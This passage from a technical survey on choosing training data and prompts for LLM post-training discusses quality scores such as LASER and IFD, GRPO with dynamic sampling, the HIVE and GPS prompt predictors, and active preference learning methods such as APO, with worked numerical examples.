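5. Each type of task gets a quota. Within a type, the method groups similar prompts into clusters and takes the pair with the highest $p$ from each, skipping clusters whose best pair scores too low. It fills any remaining places with the highest-scoring pairs left over.

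LASER's quality scorers check the solution itself, because general judges may miss errors that only such a check would find. For mathematics, LASER uses a model that rates each step of the solution and keeps the lowest rating, since one wrong step invalidates the argument. For code, a language model judges whether the program works and writes an improved version. The score depends on how many lines the model changed, and LASER halves the score if the original program was wrong.

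For generation and brainstorming, LASER counts the constraints in the prompt ($n_{\text{exp}}$) and those that the response satisfies ($n_{\text{true}}$), and computes

$$q = n_{\text{true}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{exp}}}.$$

One example prompt asks for a funny blog post about sleeping in a hammock, at least 400 words long and without the word "sleep". A response that satisfies all three constraints scores 3, and one that satisfies two scores $4/3$. A perfect response to a prompt with a single constraint scores only 1, so it ranks below the flawed blog post. LASER calls $q$ the quality of the response, but the highest possible score depends on the number of constraints in the prompt.

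Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 pairs from a pool of 707,000 and trained five models from different families. Averaged over the models and 13 benchmarks, LASER beat random selection, Deita, selection of the longest responses, and training on the whole pool, but it only matched random selection on MT-Bench. They also built a pool made up almost entirely of two types of task. LASER restored the balance, but no method clearly beat random selection, which was slightly ahead. They tested only one such pool, so the result doesn't settle how well quotas work when the data is unbalanced.

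### What the scores respond to

The table applies the three swaps to each score.

| Score | Same prompt, new response | New prompt, same response | New prompt, equally good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, accuracy | moves | moves | about the same |
| Deita, quality | moves | moves | about the same |
| Deita, complexity | same | moves | moves |
| IFD | moves | moves | moves |
| GRAPE, probability | moves | moves | never compared |
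| InsTag, number of tags | same | moves | moves |
| LASER, difficulty times quality | moves | moves | moves |

These entries follow from the definitions of the scores, but actual scores can behave differently. ChatGPT's direct scoring gave 4.5 to all four answers about the political book, even though the answers differed. IFD can change when it shouldn't, as it did in the T-SHIRT experiments when "average" was replaced with "mean".

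The last column shows whether a score only measures how well a response answers its prompt or also favors certain prompts. AlpaGasus and Deita's quality score mostly measure how well the response answers the prompt. IFD also favors certain prompts, because a correct edit and a good story get very different ratios. GRAPE has no entry because it only compares responses to the same prompt and keeps every prompt.

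Deita's complexity score depends on the prompt alone, and Mirza and colleagues found that it rises strongly with the prompt's length. They suspect the scorer uses length as a shortcut, but they say their data doesn't prove it. If they are right, both of Deita's scores partly measure length, one in the prompt and the other in the response.

### Dropping a response also drops its prompt

A filter can judge nothing but the response and still change which prompts the model trains on. Let $k(x, y)$ be 1 if the filter keeps a pair and 0 if it drops it, and let $\bar{k}(x)$ be the share of responses to $x$ that it keeps. After filtering, the data has

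$$q'(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,k(x, y)}{\bar{k}(x)}, \qquad \rho'(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\bar{k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} \rho(x')\,\bar{k}(x')}.$$

If a prompt has ten responses and the filter drops the three that name Zuma, the prompt stays and its responses improve. But if every prompt has only one response, as in Alpaca, dropping a response also drops its prompt, and $\bar{k}(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The remaining prompts keep the responses they had, so although AlpaGasus judged responses, it changed only the set of prompts.

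This change can be large when good responses are rarer for some tasks than for others. Suppose half of a pool is writing and half is coding, and a filter keeps 40% of the writing pairs and 20% of the coding pairs. Coding then makes up a third of the selected data. AlpaGasus's filter removed a disproportionate share of coding pairs. A response filter can therefore leave gaps in the data even when every response it keeps is good, and it may entirely remove a dull but useful kind of prompt.

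This also explains why some researchers describe the field in the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier perplexity-based methods select instructions, which is true of what those methods change, even though they compute perplexity on the response. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say in *R.I.P.* that most data curation techniques rely on heuristics or on model judgements "given the training inputs". If "inputs" means prompts, that doesn't fit AlpaGasus or Deita's quality score, both of which need the response. It may mean the training examples as they stand, since R.I.P. instead chooses prompts using a set of responses to each one, usually written by the model being trained.

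Zhang and colleagues also point out that good prompts are harder to collect than good responses. When that is so, a developer would do better to find or write another response than to discard a prompt because of its response. Using quotas, as LASER does, takes less work and keeps the balance between types of task, but it still discards individual prompts.

### When the prompt is the problem

Writing a new response doesn't help if no good response is possible. Suppose a user writes "Fix this paragraph" but forgets to include it. The best reply asks for the missing text, because any attempt to do the task has to invent it. "Design a company logo" is a milder case, because a text-only model can describe a logo but can't fully do what the prompt asks.

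The highest score a judge $J$ can give any response to a prompt $x$ is $\max_y J(x, y)$, which depends on the prompt. A low score for a single response can therefore mean that the writer did badly or that no response to the prompt could score well. Rewriting the response is worthwhile only in the first case, but the filter drops the pair in both.

Yu and colleagues assume that unclear, ambiguous or contradictory prompts lead to responses that are poor and vary a lot in quality. They tested this in preference training with DPO, mostly on the model's own responses, so their results don't carry over directly to instruction tuning, where the model imitates fixed responses. A skilled writer of such responses may have guessed what the user meant or asked for clarification. The response is then good even though the prompt is poor, and training on it may teach the model to handle unclear requests.

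The objection limits what a developer can learn from a response score, but the argument from imitation still holds. A bad response is a wrong target for imitation even if a bad prompt produced it, and a response filter will remove it either way.

### Training on the prompt as well

The argument also depends on leaving the prompt out of the loss, and some experiments do better with it in. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, add the prompt's own tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ to the usual loss:

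$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Instruction modelling adds a training loss on the prompt, excluding the fixed markers that separate prompt and response. The model then learns to imitate prompts as well as responses. A garbled prompt becomes a wrong target, just as a bad response is, so a filter would have a reason to check how both are written.

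Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with both losses on several datasets. On 9,229 pairs chosen with the AlpaGasus method, instruction modelling raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 21.5 to 30.8 and the average over 18 other language tasks from 45.5 to 48.0. The untuned base model scored 49.3 on those tasks, so instruction modelling prevented much of the drop that ordinary instruction tuning caused. On LIMA, the win rate hardly changed, at 33.1 with the usual loss and 32.9 with instruction modelling.

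The benefit was largest when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues suggest the method for these cases, not as a replacement for ordinary instruction tuning. They think the extra term reduces overfitting. In their LIMA experiment, the average loss on the training responses rose from 1.37 to 1.45, while the loss on responses from a different dataset fell from 1.32 to 1.17.

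If the gain comes from less overfitting, the content of the prompts may matter little. NEFTune keeps the usual loss but adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens during training. On the same 9,229 pairs, it reached a win rate of 31.6, slightly higher than instruction modelling. But it raised the average over the 18 tasks by only half a point, so noise doesn't explain the whole effect.

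*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* reports a much larger search, with 525 training runs covering 35 combinations of weights for prompt and response tokens on five models and three datasets. The usual loss, which gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1, did not have the best average in any of the 15 settings. The best combination improved on it by a relative 6.55% on average, but six of the gains were above 10% and the other nine were below 5%.

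These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the best weights for each setting on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. With 35 combinations to choose from, one will often beat the usual loss by luck. At least one gain also did not come from the prompt. For Mistral 7B trained on Tülu 2 data, the best prompt weight was zero, which removes the prompt from the formula, so a lower response weight only multiplies the usual loss by a constant. This setting still scored 64.7, against 63.7 for the usual loss.

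A result that is harder to explain away comes from runs with a response weight of zero, where the model trained on prompt tokens alone. With Tülu 2 data, these models improved on the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the smaller datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit. Training on responses still clearly helps in conversation, but a model can learn something about following instructions without imitating any responses. In the argument from imitation, the prompt is only a condition on the response, so the argument doesn't account for this result.

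### How far the claim holds

Many of the scores used to filter instruction-tuning data judge the response, but not all do. InsTag and Deita's complexity score don't use the response, and LASER scores the prompt separately. IFD uses the response but ends up ranking prompts by type of task.

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate responses, which is a reason to filter data by response quality. This reasoning holds only if the loss leaves out the prompt and the pool contains enough bad responses to do harm. Deita's comparison of its two scores is consistent with the second condition. Selecting by response quality did slightly better on the weaker pool, and selecting by prompt complexity did slightly better on the stronger one, though differences this small could be chance.

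If a pool contains only checked solutions or answers from strong models, a response filter has few wrong responses to remove. It still discards prompts along with the responses it rejects, which can upset the balance of tasks while improving response quality little. For such a pool, the fact that a model learns to imitate its training responses is no reason to prefer a response filter over choosing prompts directly.

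## What a prompt contributes when the model writes the responses

Before an RLHF round, a developer has no responses to filter. Filtering them afterwards also makes less sense than in instruction tuning, because the model can learn from a bad response without being trained to imitate it. The clearest example is mathematics with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

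### From target to evidence

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, has the policy write $G$ responses to a prompt and compares them with each other. A response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\text{std}(r)$ the standard deviation. Apart from some refinements that limit the size of each step, the prompt changes the policy's parameters in the direction

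$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of gradient but gives every written response a positive weight. In GRPO the weight can be negative, in which case the update makes the response less likely.

Suppose the policy answers the question about South Africa's president eight times, naming Cyril Ramaphosa twice and Jacob Zuma six times. The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. The six wrong answers therefore help move the policy towards Ramaphosa, whereas instruction tuning on the same eight answers would teach the model to name Zuma three quarters of the time.

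### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty, which has nothing to do with whether the answers were right. The same happens if all eight are wrong. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of such a group is

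$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1 - p)^G.$$

| Success rate | No signal with 8 responses | No signal with 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |

A hard problem might have a success rate of 0.02 at the start of training, 0.5 halfway through and 0.9 at the end. With 8 responses, it gives a signal about one time in seven at the start, almost always at the halfway point, and a little more than half the time at the end. The problem's value therefore depends on the current policy, and a list of good prompts made before training goes out of date.

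*DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing during training. This left fewer useful prompts in each batch, which makes the gradient smaller and noisier. Dong and colleagues' DPO recipe would have the same problem if the reward were always 0 or 1, because responses with equal rewards can't be paired as best and worst.

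### Sampling first and discarding

DAPO's answer, called dynamic sampling, is to find the useless prompts by trying them:

1. Draw prompts at random and let the current policy write 16 responses to each.
2. Check the answers, and discard every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong.
3. Keep drawing until the batch is full, then update the policy.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30. Four other changes to the algorithm raised this to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. The 8-point gain is large, but they tested dynamic sampling only on top of the other changes, so it might contribute more or less without them.

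Dynamic sampling generates responses that it never trains on. If half of the prompts give no signal, it has to sample two prompts for each one it keeps. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training down, because the time for a batch depends mostly on its few longest responses, and reports a run that reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. Later studies timed the method on other models and found that it added considerable time.

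Dynamic sampling also tends to discard hard prompts, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. At a success rate of 0.02, a group of 8 responses has a 15% chance of containing a correct one, so the policy rarely learns from such a prompt. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more responses for hard prompts. With 64 responses, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 73%, but generating them would take eight times as much compute.

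*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling could also lower accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only worse ones to compare. But DAPO keeps or discards a prompt's whole group of responses, so this explanation doesn't fit, and the cause remains unclear.

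### Predicting from a prompt's history

A developer can avoid sampling useless groups by predicting which prompts will give a signal. The method that takes the least compute is to use the results from the last time the policy tried each prompt. An earlier method, GRESO, skips prompts whose recent groups all had equal rewards, but its records become outdated as the policy learns. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that many prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000 of a training run. They measured usefulness by the size of the gradient, which was largest for prompts of medium difficulty on which the policy was also uncertain about what to write.

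Their method, HIVE, therefore uses history only for a first cut:

1. Give each prompt a history score of $e^z$, but never less than 0.01. Here $z$ is the number of most recent visits in a row that gave no signal, and $e$ is a probability that HIVE adjusts during training. With $e = 0.5$ and three such visits, the score is 0.125.
2. Average this with a second score for how uncertain the policy was when it last answered the prompt. Keep the prompt as a candidate with the resulting probability.
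3. Run the current policy over the text of each candidate, without generating a response, and measure how uncertain it is about the next token of the prompt. Keep the half with the highest uncertainty.

The floor of 0.01 gives a prompt that was once too hard another chance after the policy improves. The third step measures how predictable a problem's wording is, not how hard the problem is to solve. Wu and colleagues prove that this measure ranks prompts usefully if uncertainty about the prompt and uncertainty about the response are nearly proportional, up to a constant, but that is an assumption. Their experiment is better evidence. When they replaced the measure with prompt length, the share of rare tokens and other surface features, the average score over six mathematics tests fell from 48.8 to between 43.6 and 45.1.

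HIVE shortened the total training time of five models by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3 compared with dynamic sampling. The largest saving was with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which generated 3.9 million responses instead of 13.1 million and trained for 86 hours instead of 198. Measuring the prompts took less than a second per step, while generating responses took about 147 seconds. GRESO provides most of this saving too, and HIVE was 5% to 24% faster than GRESO.

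HIVE was about as accurate as dynamic sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, its average score was higher, at 59.7 against 57.8, but nearly all of that lead comes from MATH-500, where HIVE scored 93.0 and dynamic sampling 82.9. The 93.0 looks anomalous, because HIVE scored 82.6 on that test when it trained the same model on a different dataset. On the other five tests, the lead averages 0.2 points. The main comparison leaves out GRPO with randomly drawn prompts, so it shows that HIVE needs less compute than dynamic sampling but not how much either one improves on random selection.

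### Predicting with a small model

Records of each prompt's results can't help with prompts the policy has never tried. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPS, a method that trains a small model on the rewards of all prompts so far. This model keeps a compact description of the policy's current state and uses it to predict the success rate $\hat{p}(x)$ of any prompt, including new ones. For example, if the policy has recently started solving some geometry problems, the predicted success rate of similar problems can rise.

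GPS then builds a batch one prompt at a time. It favours prompts with a high value of $-(\hat{p}(x) - 0.5)^2$, which is 0 at a predicted success rate of 0.5, −0.04 at 0.7 and −0.16 at 0.9. It also adds a bonus for distance from the other prompts in the batch and from those in the previous batch. Without this bonus, a batch could fill with near-copies of one problem of the right difficulty. Performance dropped substantially when Qu and colleagues removed the bonus.

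They trained two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on 40,300 competition problems and averaged the accuracy over five mathematics tests. Their comparison includes random prompts:

| How prompts are chosen | 1.5B model, accuracy | Hours | 7B model, accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| GRESO | 55.2 | 27 | 65.8 | 53 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

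Dynamic sampling nearly doubled the training time for a gain of about 1.5 points. GPS matched or slightly exceeded that gain. It added no training time for the smaller model and 9 hours for the larger one, whose responses became longer. On a number puzzle that tests logical reasoning, GPS gained 4.1 to 5.7 points over random prompts. Qu and colleagues also report that GPS trained 1.4 to 2 times as fast as random selection, but they measured speed in training steps, which overstates the hours saved when each step takes longer.

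### Prompt selection with an equal budget

Gains of 1 or 2 points could come from a lucky run or a badly tuned baseline. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested for both. They gave each method the same number of generated tokens, counting any that it discarded, and repeated most comparisons with many random seeds. They also wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study. (The title refers to the other half of the paper, on rewards for single steps of a solution, which did not pay for their cost.)

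Singh and colleagues' selection rule draws 24 candidate prompts for each update. A simple regression predicts the success rate of each one from the policy's internal state after it processes the prompt. The policy trains on the 6 candidates with predictions nearest 0.5 and on 2 others chosen at random, writing 8 responses to each. They tested the rule on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems of medium and high difficulty as the main pool.

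Selection helped two of the six models. Qwen3 0.6B gained 1.7 points (54 seeds) and Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 0.8 points (60 seeds). With equal training time instead of equal tokens, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both gains also appeared on 1,543 problems that the earlier studies had not used for testing. Choosing 8 of the same 24 candidates at random did clearly worse than the rule, so the benefit came from which prompts the rule chose. The other four models showed no significant gain on this pool.

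Dynamic sampling lowered scores by 1.8 points in tests on Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, because the discarded responses used up part of the budget. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 8-point gain *DAPO* reports, since that comparison didn't hold the number of tokens fixed and used a much larger model.

The results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for why selection works, which is that it avoids groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and so provide no signal. At the standard learning rate, choosing prompts near 0.5 always raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers, by 8 to 19 percentage points, but accuracy didn't rise most where this share rose most. Groups without a signal waste computation, but avoiding them isn't enough to make a better model.

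The average difficulty of the candidates predicted whether selection helped. Choosing prompts with a success rate nearest 0.5 shifts training towards easier prompts if the policy fails on most candidates, and towards harder ones if it already solves most of them. Selection brought gains in the first case and none in the second. Singh and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing the first results, then tested it with six new predictions. Five were correct, but four of those predicted no gain, which was the usual outcome anyway. The incorrect one predicted a gain for Llama 3.2 1B, where they found no significant gain. The most direct test kept the model and prompts the same but aimed for a success rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower for Qwen3 0.6B and 1.0 point lower for Qwen2.5 1.5B than when aiming for 0.5, which eliminated both gains.

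Even where selection worked, it mostly gave the model a head start. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the lead peaked at 2.6 points less than a fifth of the way through the budget, then shrank to 0.8. When Qwen3 0.6B trained for twice as long, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary GRPO matched selection on Qwen3 0.6B when its learning rate was doubled. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it came within half a point of selection when the learning rate started at double and fell steadily. A developer who has to stop early can still save about a fifth of the tokens by selecting prompts.

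These experiments used small models and short training runs, so GPS's gains on larger models may hold up better. But Qu and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a retuned learning rate, and their gains of 1.6 to 1.9 points are about the same as the gain from retuning alone on Qwen3 0.6B.

### What carries over to human preferences

A prompt's value depends on the policy in RLHF too. Once a policy gives nearly the same good answer every time, comparing its answers teaches it little, whether a program or a person judges them. Much of the rest of this analysis depends on the reward being 0 or 1.

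The rule of choosing prompts with a success rate near 0.5 has no direct equivalent when a reward model trained on preferences scores the responses. The reward model gives each response a score such as 2.7, and there is no natural score above which a poem or a piece of advice counts as correct. A developer could set a threshold, but under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards on different prompts aren't comparable. The spread of rewards within a group of responses to one prompt can still be used to choose prompts, because it depends only on differences between those rewards.

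A graded reward also makes exact ties rare, so almost every group appears to give a signal. Suppose a reward model scores four responses at 3.01 and four at 2.99. The standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO's advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, the same as for a mathematics problem with four right and four wrong answers. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.02, the update mostly follows noise. With learned rewards, a group whose spread is no larger than the reward model's error is the counterpart of a group without a signal, but a developer can't recognise it from the scores alone.

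Prompt selection can make reward model errors more harmful. Selecting prompts for a large spread in reward favors those where the responses differ in quality, but also those where the reward model badly misjudges some responses. The policy can then learn to exploit those errors. *DAPO* gives this as its reason for using checked answers instead of a reward model. Some methods for preference data try to choose prompts that reduce uncertainty about what people prefer, and others use the reward gap to judge the prompt.

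Dynamic sampling transfers least well to settings where people judge the responses. It can discard a prompt only after its responses have been scored. A program can score them almost for free, but with human judges, every discarded group would waste paid labels. Predicting which prompts are useful could therefore save more with human judges than it does in mathematics, if the predictions are good.

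There is little direct evidence. Wu and colleagues tried HIVE on small Sudoku puzzles with partial credit. An exact solution earned 1, and any other answer earned 0.9 times the share of correct cells. With HIVE, the model solved 62.7% of the puzzles, compared with 61.1% with GRESO, and generated 17% fewer responses. Each method was run only once, and a program computed the graded reward without error. Qu and colleagues also say that GPS works with continuous rewards. Neither result involves a noisy or learned reward.

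### Instruction tuning can follow the model too

One might object that prompt value isn't special in depending on the policy, because the value of an instruction-tuning pair can change during training as well. A filter that scores the data once ignores this, but nothing prevents a developer from scoring it again. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, did so without the cost of running the model over the whole dataset each time. Their method reuses the losses that training computes anyway and gives each pair the score

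$$u_t = (1 - b)\,\big(L_{t-1} + \Delta L_t\big) + b\,u_{t-1},$$

where $L_{t-1}$ is the model's latest loss on the response, $\Delta L_t$ is an estimate of how the next update will change it, and $b$ sets how much the old score counts. With $b = 0.1$, a loss of 1.5, an expected change of $-0.2$ and an old score of 1.8, the new score is 1.35. LEAD groups pairs by IFD and type of task, learns which difficulty groups currently give the largest fall in these scores, and trains on the highest-scoring pairs from them.

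Only 67% of the 15,000 pairs that scored highest at the start were still among the top 15,000 in later rounds. To test whether this change matters, Lin and colleagues selected pairs by their current loss, either once or repeatedly. Repeated selection modestly raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on four tests, from 63.2 to 64.3. The complete method reached 66.6, compared with 57.7 for a random sample, but more than half of that lead came from the multilingual test TyDi QA.

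The objection is therefore right that the value of training data depends on the model in both settings. The remaining difference is that a developer can measure an instruction-tuning pair's exact loss under the current model with one pass over the pair, but in RLHF has to sample responses first or guess.

Like IFD, selecting pairs by high loss can favour wrong responses, which the model then learns to imitate. GRPO avoids this problem when the checker is reliable, because a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage.

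## Choosing prompts to reduce uncertainty about human preferences

When people judge the responses, every comparison costs money, and many comparisons would hardly change the reward model. Active learning reserves a limited number of labels for the examples that the current model is least certain about. In RLHF, each example is a prompt with two responses, so a developer can look for uncertain examples by choosing the prompts, the responses or both. The mathematical case for active learning is clear, but in recent experiments random selection has often worked as well.

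### Uncertainty that labels can remove

A reward model can predict that two responses are equally likely to be preferred either because people are evenly split or because it has no evidence either way. Suppose users ask for a short birthday poem, and thousands of labels show that half of them prefer the version that rhymes. A prediction of one half is then accurate, and another label won't change it. The model may also predict one half for a prompt unlike anything in its training data, but in that case a few labels could change the prediction a lot.

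Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, separate the two cases with a reward model that gives many estimates instead of one. The estimates should agree where the labels so far settle the matter and differ elsewhere. Let $p_z$ be estimate $z$ of the probability that a random rater prefers the first response, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these estimates. The variance of the next label then splits into two parts:

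$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big] + \text{Var}_z(p_z).$$

The first term comes from disagreement between raters, which collecting more labels can't remove. The second comes from the model's lack of evidence, which more labels can reduce. If every estimate is 0.5, the two terms are 0.25 and 0. If half the estimates are 0.1 and half are 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the terms are 0.09 and 0.16. A rule called infomax picks the pair of responses with the largest second term.

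The rule that near-even comparisons are the most informative holds only while the reward difference is unknown. Once the model has learned that people are evenly split, more labels only confirm it.

The second term depends on the spread of the estimates, so it misses errors they all share. If they all overrate long answers, the term is small even though the model is wrong. The split also treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared reward. More labels on the birthday poems would confirm that people disagree, but they wouldn't show which poem a particular user wants.

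### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and both responses by their uncertainty. Their method, APO, assumes that the reward is linear, $r(x, y) = \phi(x, y)^\top \theta$. Here $\phi(x, y)$ is a vector of features, for instance from a language model without its last layer, and $\theta$ is an unknown vector of weights. A comparison can reveal only a difference in reward, so what matters is the difference in features, $z = \phi(x, y) - \phi(x, y')$. The uncertainty of a triple is

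$$b(x, y, y') = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top.$$

The sum runs over the comparisons already labeled, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins comparison $s$, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The matrix $H$ measures how much information the labels provide about each direction in feature space. A triple is uncertain if its $z$ points in a direction that few labeled comparisons cover.

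The method repeats three steps until the labels run out:

1. Fit $\theta$ to all the labels so far.
2. Compute $b$ for every prompt and every pair of responses to it.
3. Ask an annotator to label the triple with the highest $b$.

Consider an example with two features, $\lambda = 1$ and the factors $p_s(1-p_s)$ left out. After nine labels on comparisons with $z = (1, 0)$, the matrix $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. A tenth comparison of the same kind has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/10} \approx 0.32$, while one with $z = (0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, so APO selects the latter.

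An earlier method chose the prompt and one response this way but drew the other response at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response will nearly always lose the comparison, so the label adds little information.

### A prompt that random sampling misses

Das and colleagues prove that the usual method of choosing prompts at random can fail. They construct a case with $N$ prompts and $T$ labels in which the outcome depends on a single prompt.

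In this example, there are $N = 1{,}000$ prompts and 50 labels. Each prompt has two responses, and the first is always better. The feature difference is $z = (1, 0)$ for 999 ordinary prompts and $z = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ for the remaining prompt. The true weights are $\theta^* = \alpha\,(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which gives the better response an advantage of $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. The proof sets $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, which is about 13.8 here, so the advantage is about 6.9 and annotators choose the better response with probability 0.999.

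The chance that 50 random draws all miss the unusual prompt is $0.999^{50} = 0.951$. If they all miss it, the chance that all 50 labels favour the better response is also 0.951. Both happen with probability $0.999^{100} = 0.905$, which is above the general lower bound of $1 - 2T/N = 0.9$. The labels then contain information about the first feature only, and the best-fitting weights of the permitted length are $(\alpha, 0)$. For the unusual prompt, these weights predict a difference of $-\alpha/2$, so the reward model confidently scores the worse response higher.

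APO avoids this almost immediately. All the comparisons start out equally uncertain because every $z$ has length 1. Suppose the first label goes to an ordinary prompt. With the simplified $H$ from the earlier example, the other ordinary prompts then have an uncertainty of 0.71 and the unusual one has 0.94, so APO selects the unusual prompt for the second label. If both labels favour the better response, the weights fitted to these two labels point in exactly the right direction.

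The theorem measures loss on the worst prompt:

$$R(T) = \max_{x}\Big[\max_{y} r^*(x, y) - r^*\big(x, \pi_T(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi_T(x)$ is the response chosen after $T$ labels. Random sampling loses 6.9 by this measure, but averaged over the 1,000 prompts it loses only 0.007. The worst case matters if the missed prompt concerns the dose of a medicine, say, but a chat benchmark would hardly register it. Das and colleagues also built the example for this purpose. Only one prompt depends on the second feature, and annotators almost never disagree. In real data, many prompts are likely to share any feature that matters, and a random sample would then probably include some of them.

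APO has an upper bound on the same loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. But the bound also contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value $1/(p(1-p))$ can take under any weights the method allows. In the example, $\kappa$ is about a million. With two features and 50 labels, the bound's main term, $\sqrt{\kappa d / T}$, is 200, while the largest possible loss is 6.9. APO works well in this example, but the bound guarantees nothing here unless its unspecified constant is tiny.

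### The first experiments

For larger experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the method by selecting triples in batches from a pool of ready-made pairs and leaving the factors $p_s(1-p_s)$ out of $H$. With fixed features, the uncertainty then no longer depends on annotators' answers, so a developer could choose all the triples before collecting any labels. This version is closer to choosing a varied sample than to using earlier labels to choose later triples.

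The first experiment used GPT-2 to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for annotators who like positive text. From a pool of 5,000 pairs, APO produced a more accurate reward model with 5% of the labels than random selection did with 40%. A policy trained with APO's reward model at 10% of the labels won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the random-selection reward model at 40%. APO needed far fewer labels, but the task had only one simple criterion and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

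The second experiment used Gemma-2b and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with a Mistral 7B reward model providing the true rewards. The researchers sorted pairs by the difference in reward and built a pool of 8,000. Pairs with differences between $-1$ and 1 made up 56% of this pool, against about 43% of the sorted data. They chose this mix to show the value of careful selection, and they say random sampling is more likely to do harm in this setting. With 2,000 labels for each method, APO again won 60% of comparisons. This shows that APO can help when the pool contains many near-ties, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a developer would have such a pool.

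### Wide intervals and near-ties

APO's score measures the width of the range of plausible reward differences, regardless of where that range lies. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated reward difference is $3 \pm 2$ for one pair of responses and $0.2 \pm 0.5$ for another. APO would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. But that range runs from 1 to 5, so the first response is clearly better. The second pair's range runs from $-0.3$ to 0.7, so either response could be better.

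Their greedy rule picks the pair with the highest value of

$$D(z) - \big|z^\top \hat{\theta}\big|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $\hat{\theta}$ the current estimate of the weights. The first pair scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the second $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so the second gets the label.

In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than choosing by width. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with $d$ independent comparisons, where one has a small true difference $\epsilon$ and the rest have a true difference of 1. To get every comparison right, choosing by width takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule takes about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better label efficiency than existing methods on real preference data.

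Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, because a measure like $R(T)$ reflects only the worst prompt and ignores the order of all responses below the best. A policy may not need this, since choosing the worse of two responses that differ by 0.1 in reward loses only 0.1. If people like two responses equally well, the rule can keep selecting them, because no number of labels will show which is better. Zhao and Jun's guarantees exclude exact ties, but real annotators often disagree about close pairs, and the rule would use many of its labels on such pairs. They leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the final policy.

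### Random prompts with chosen responses

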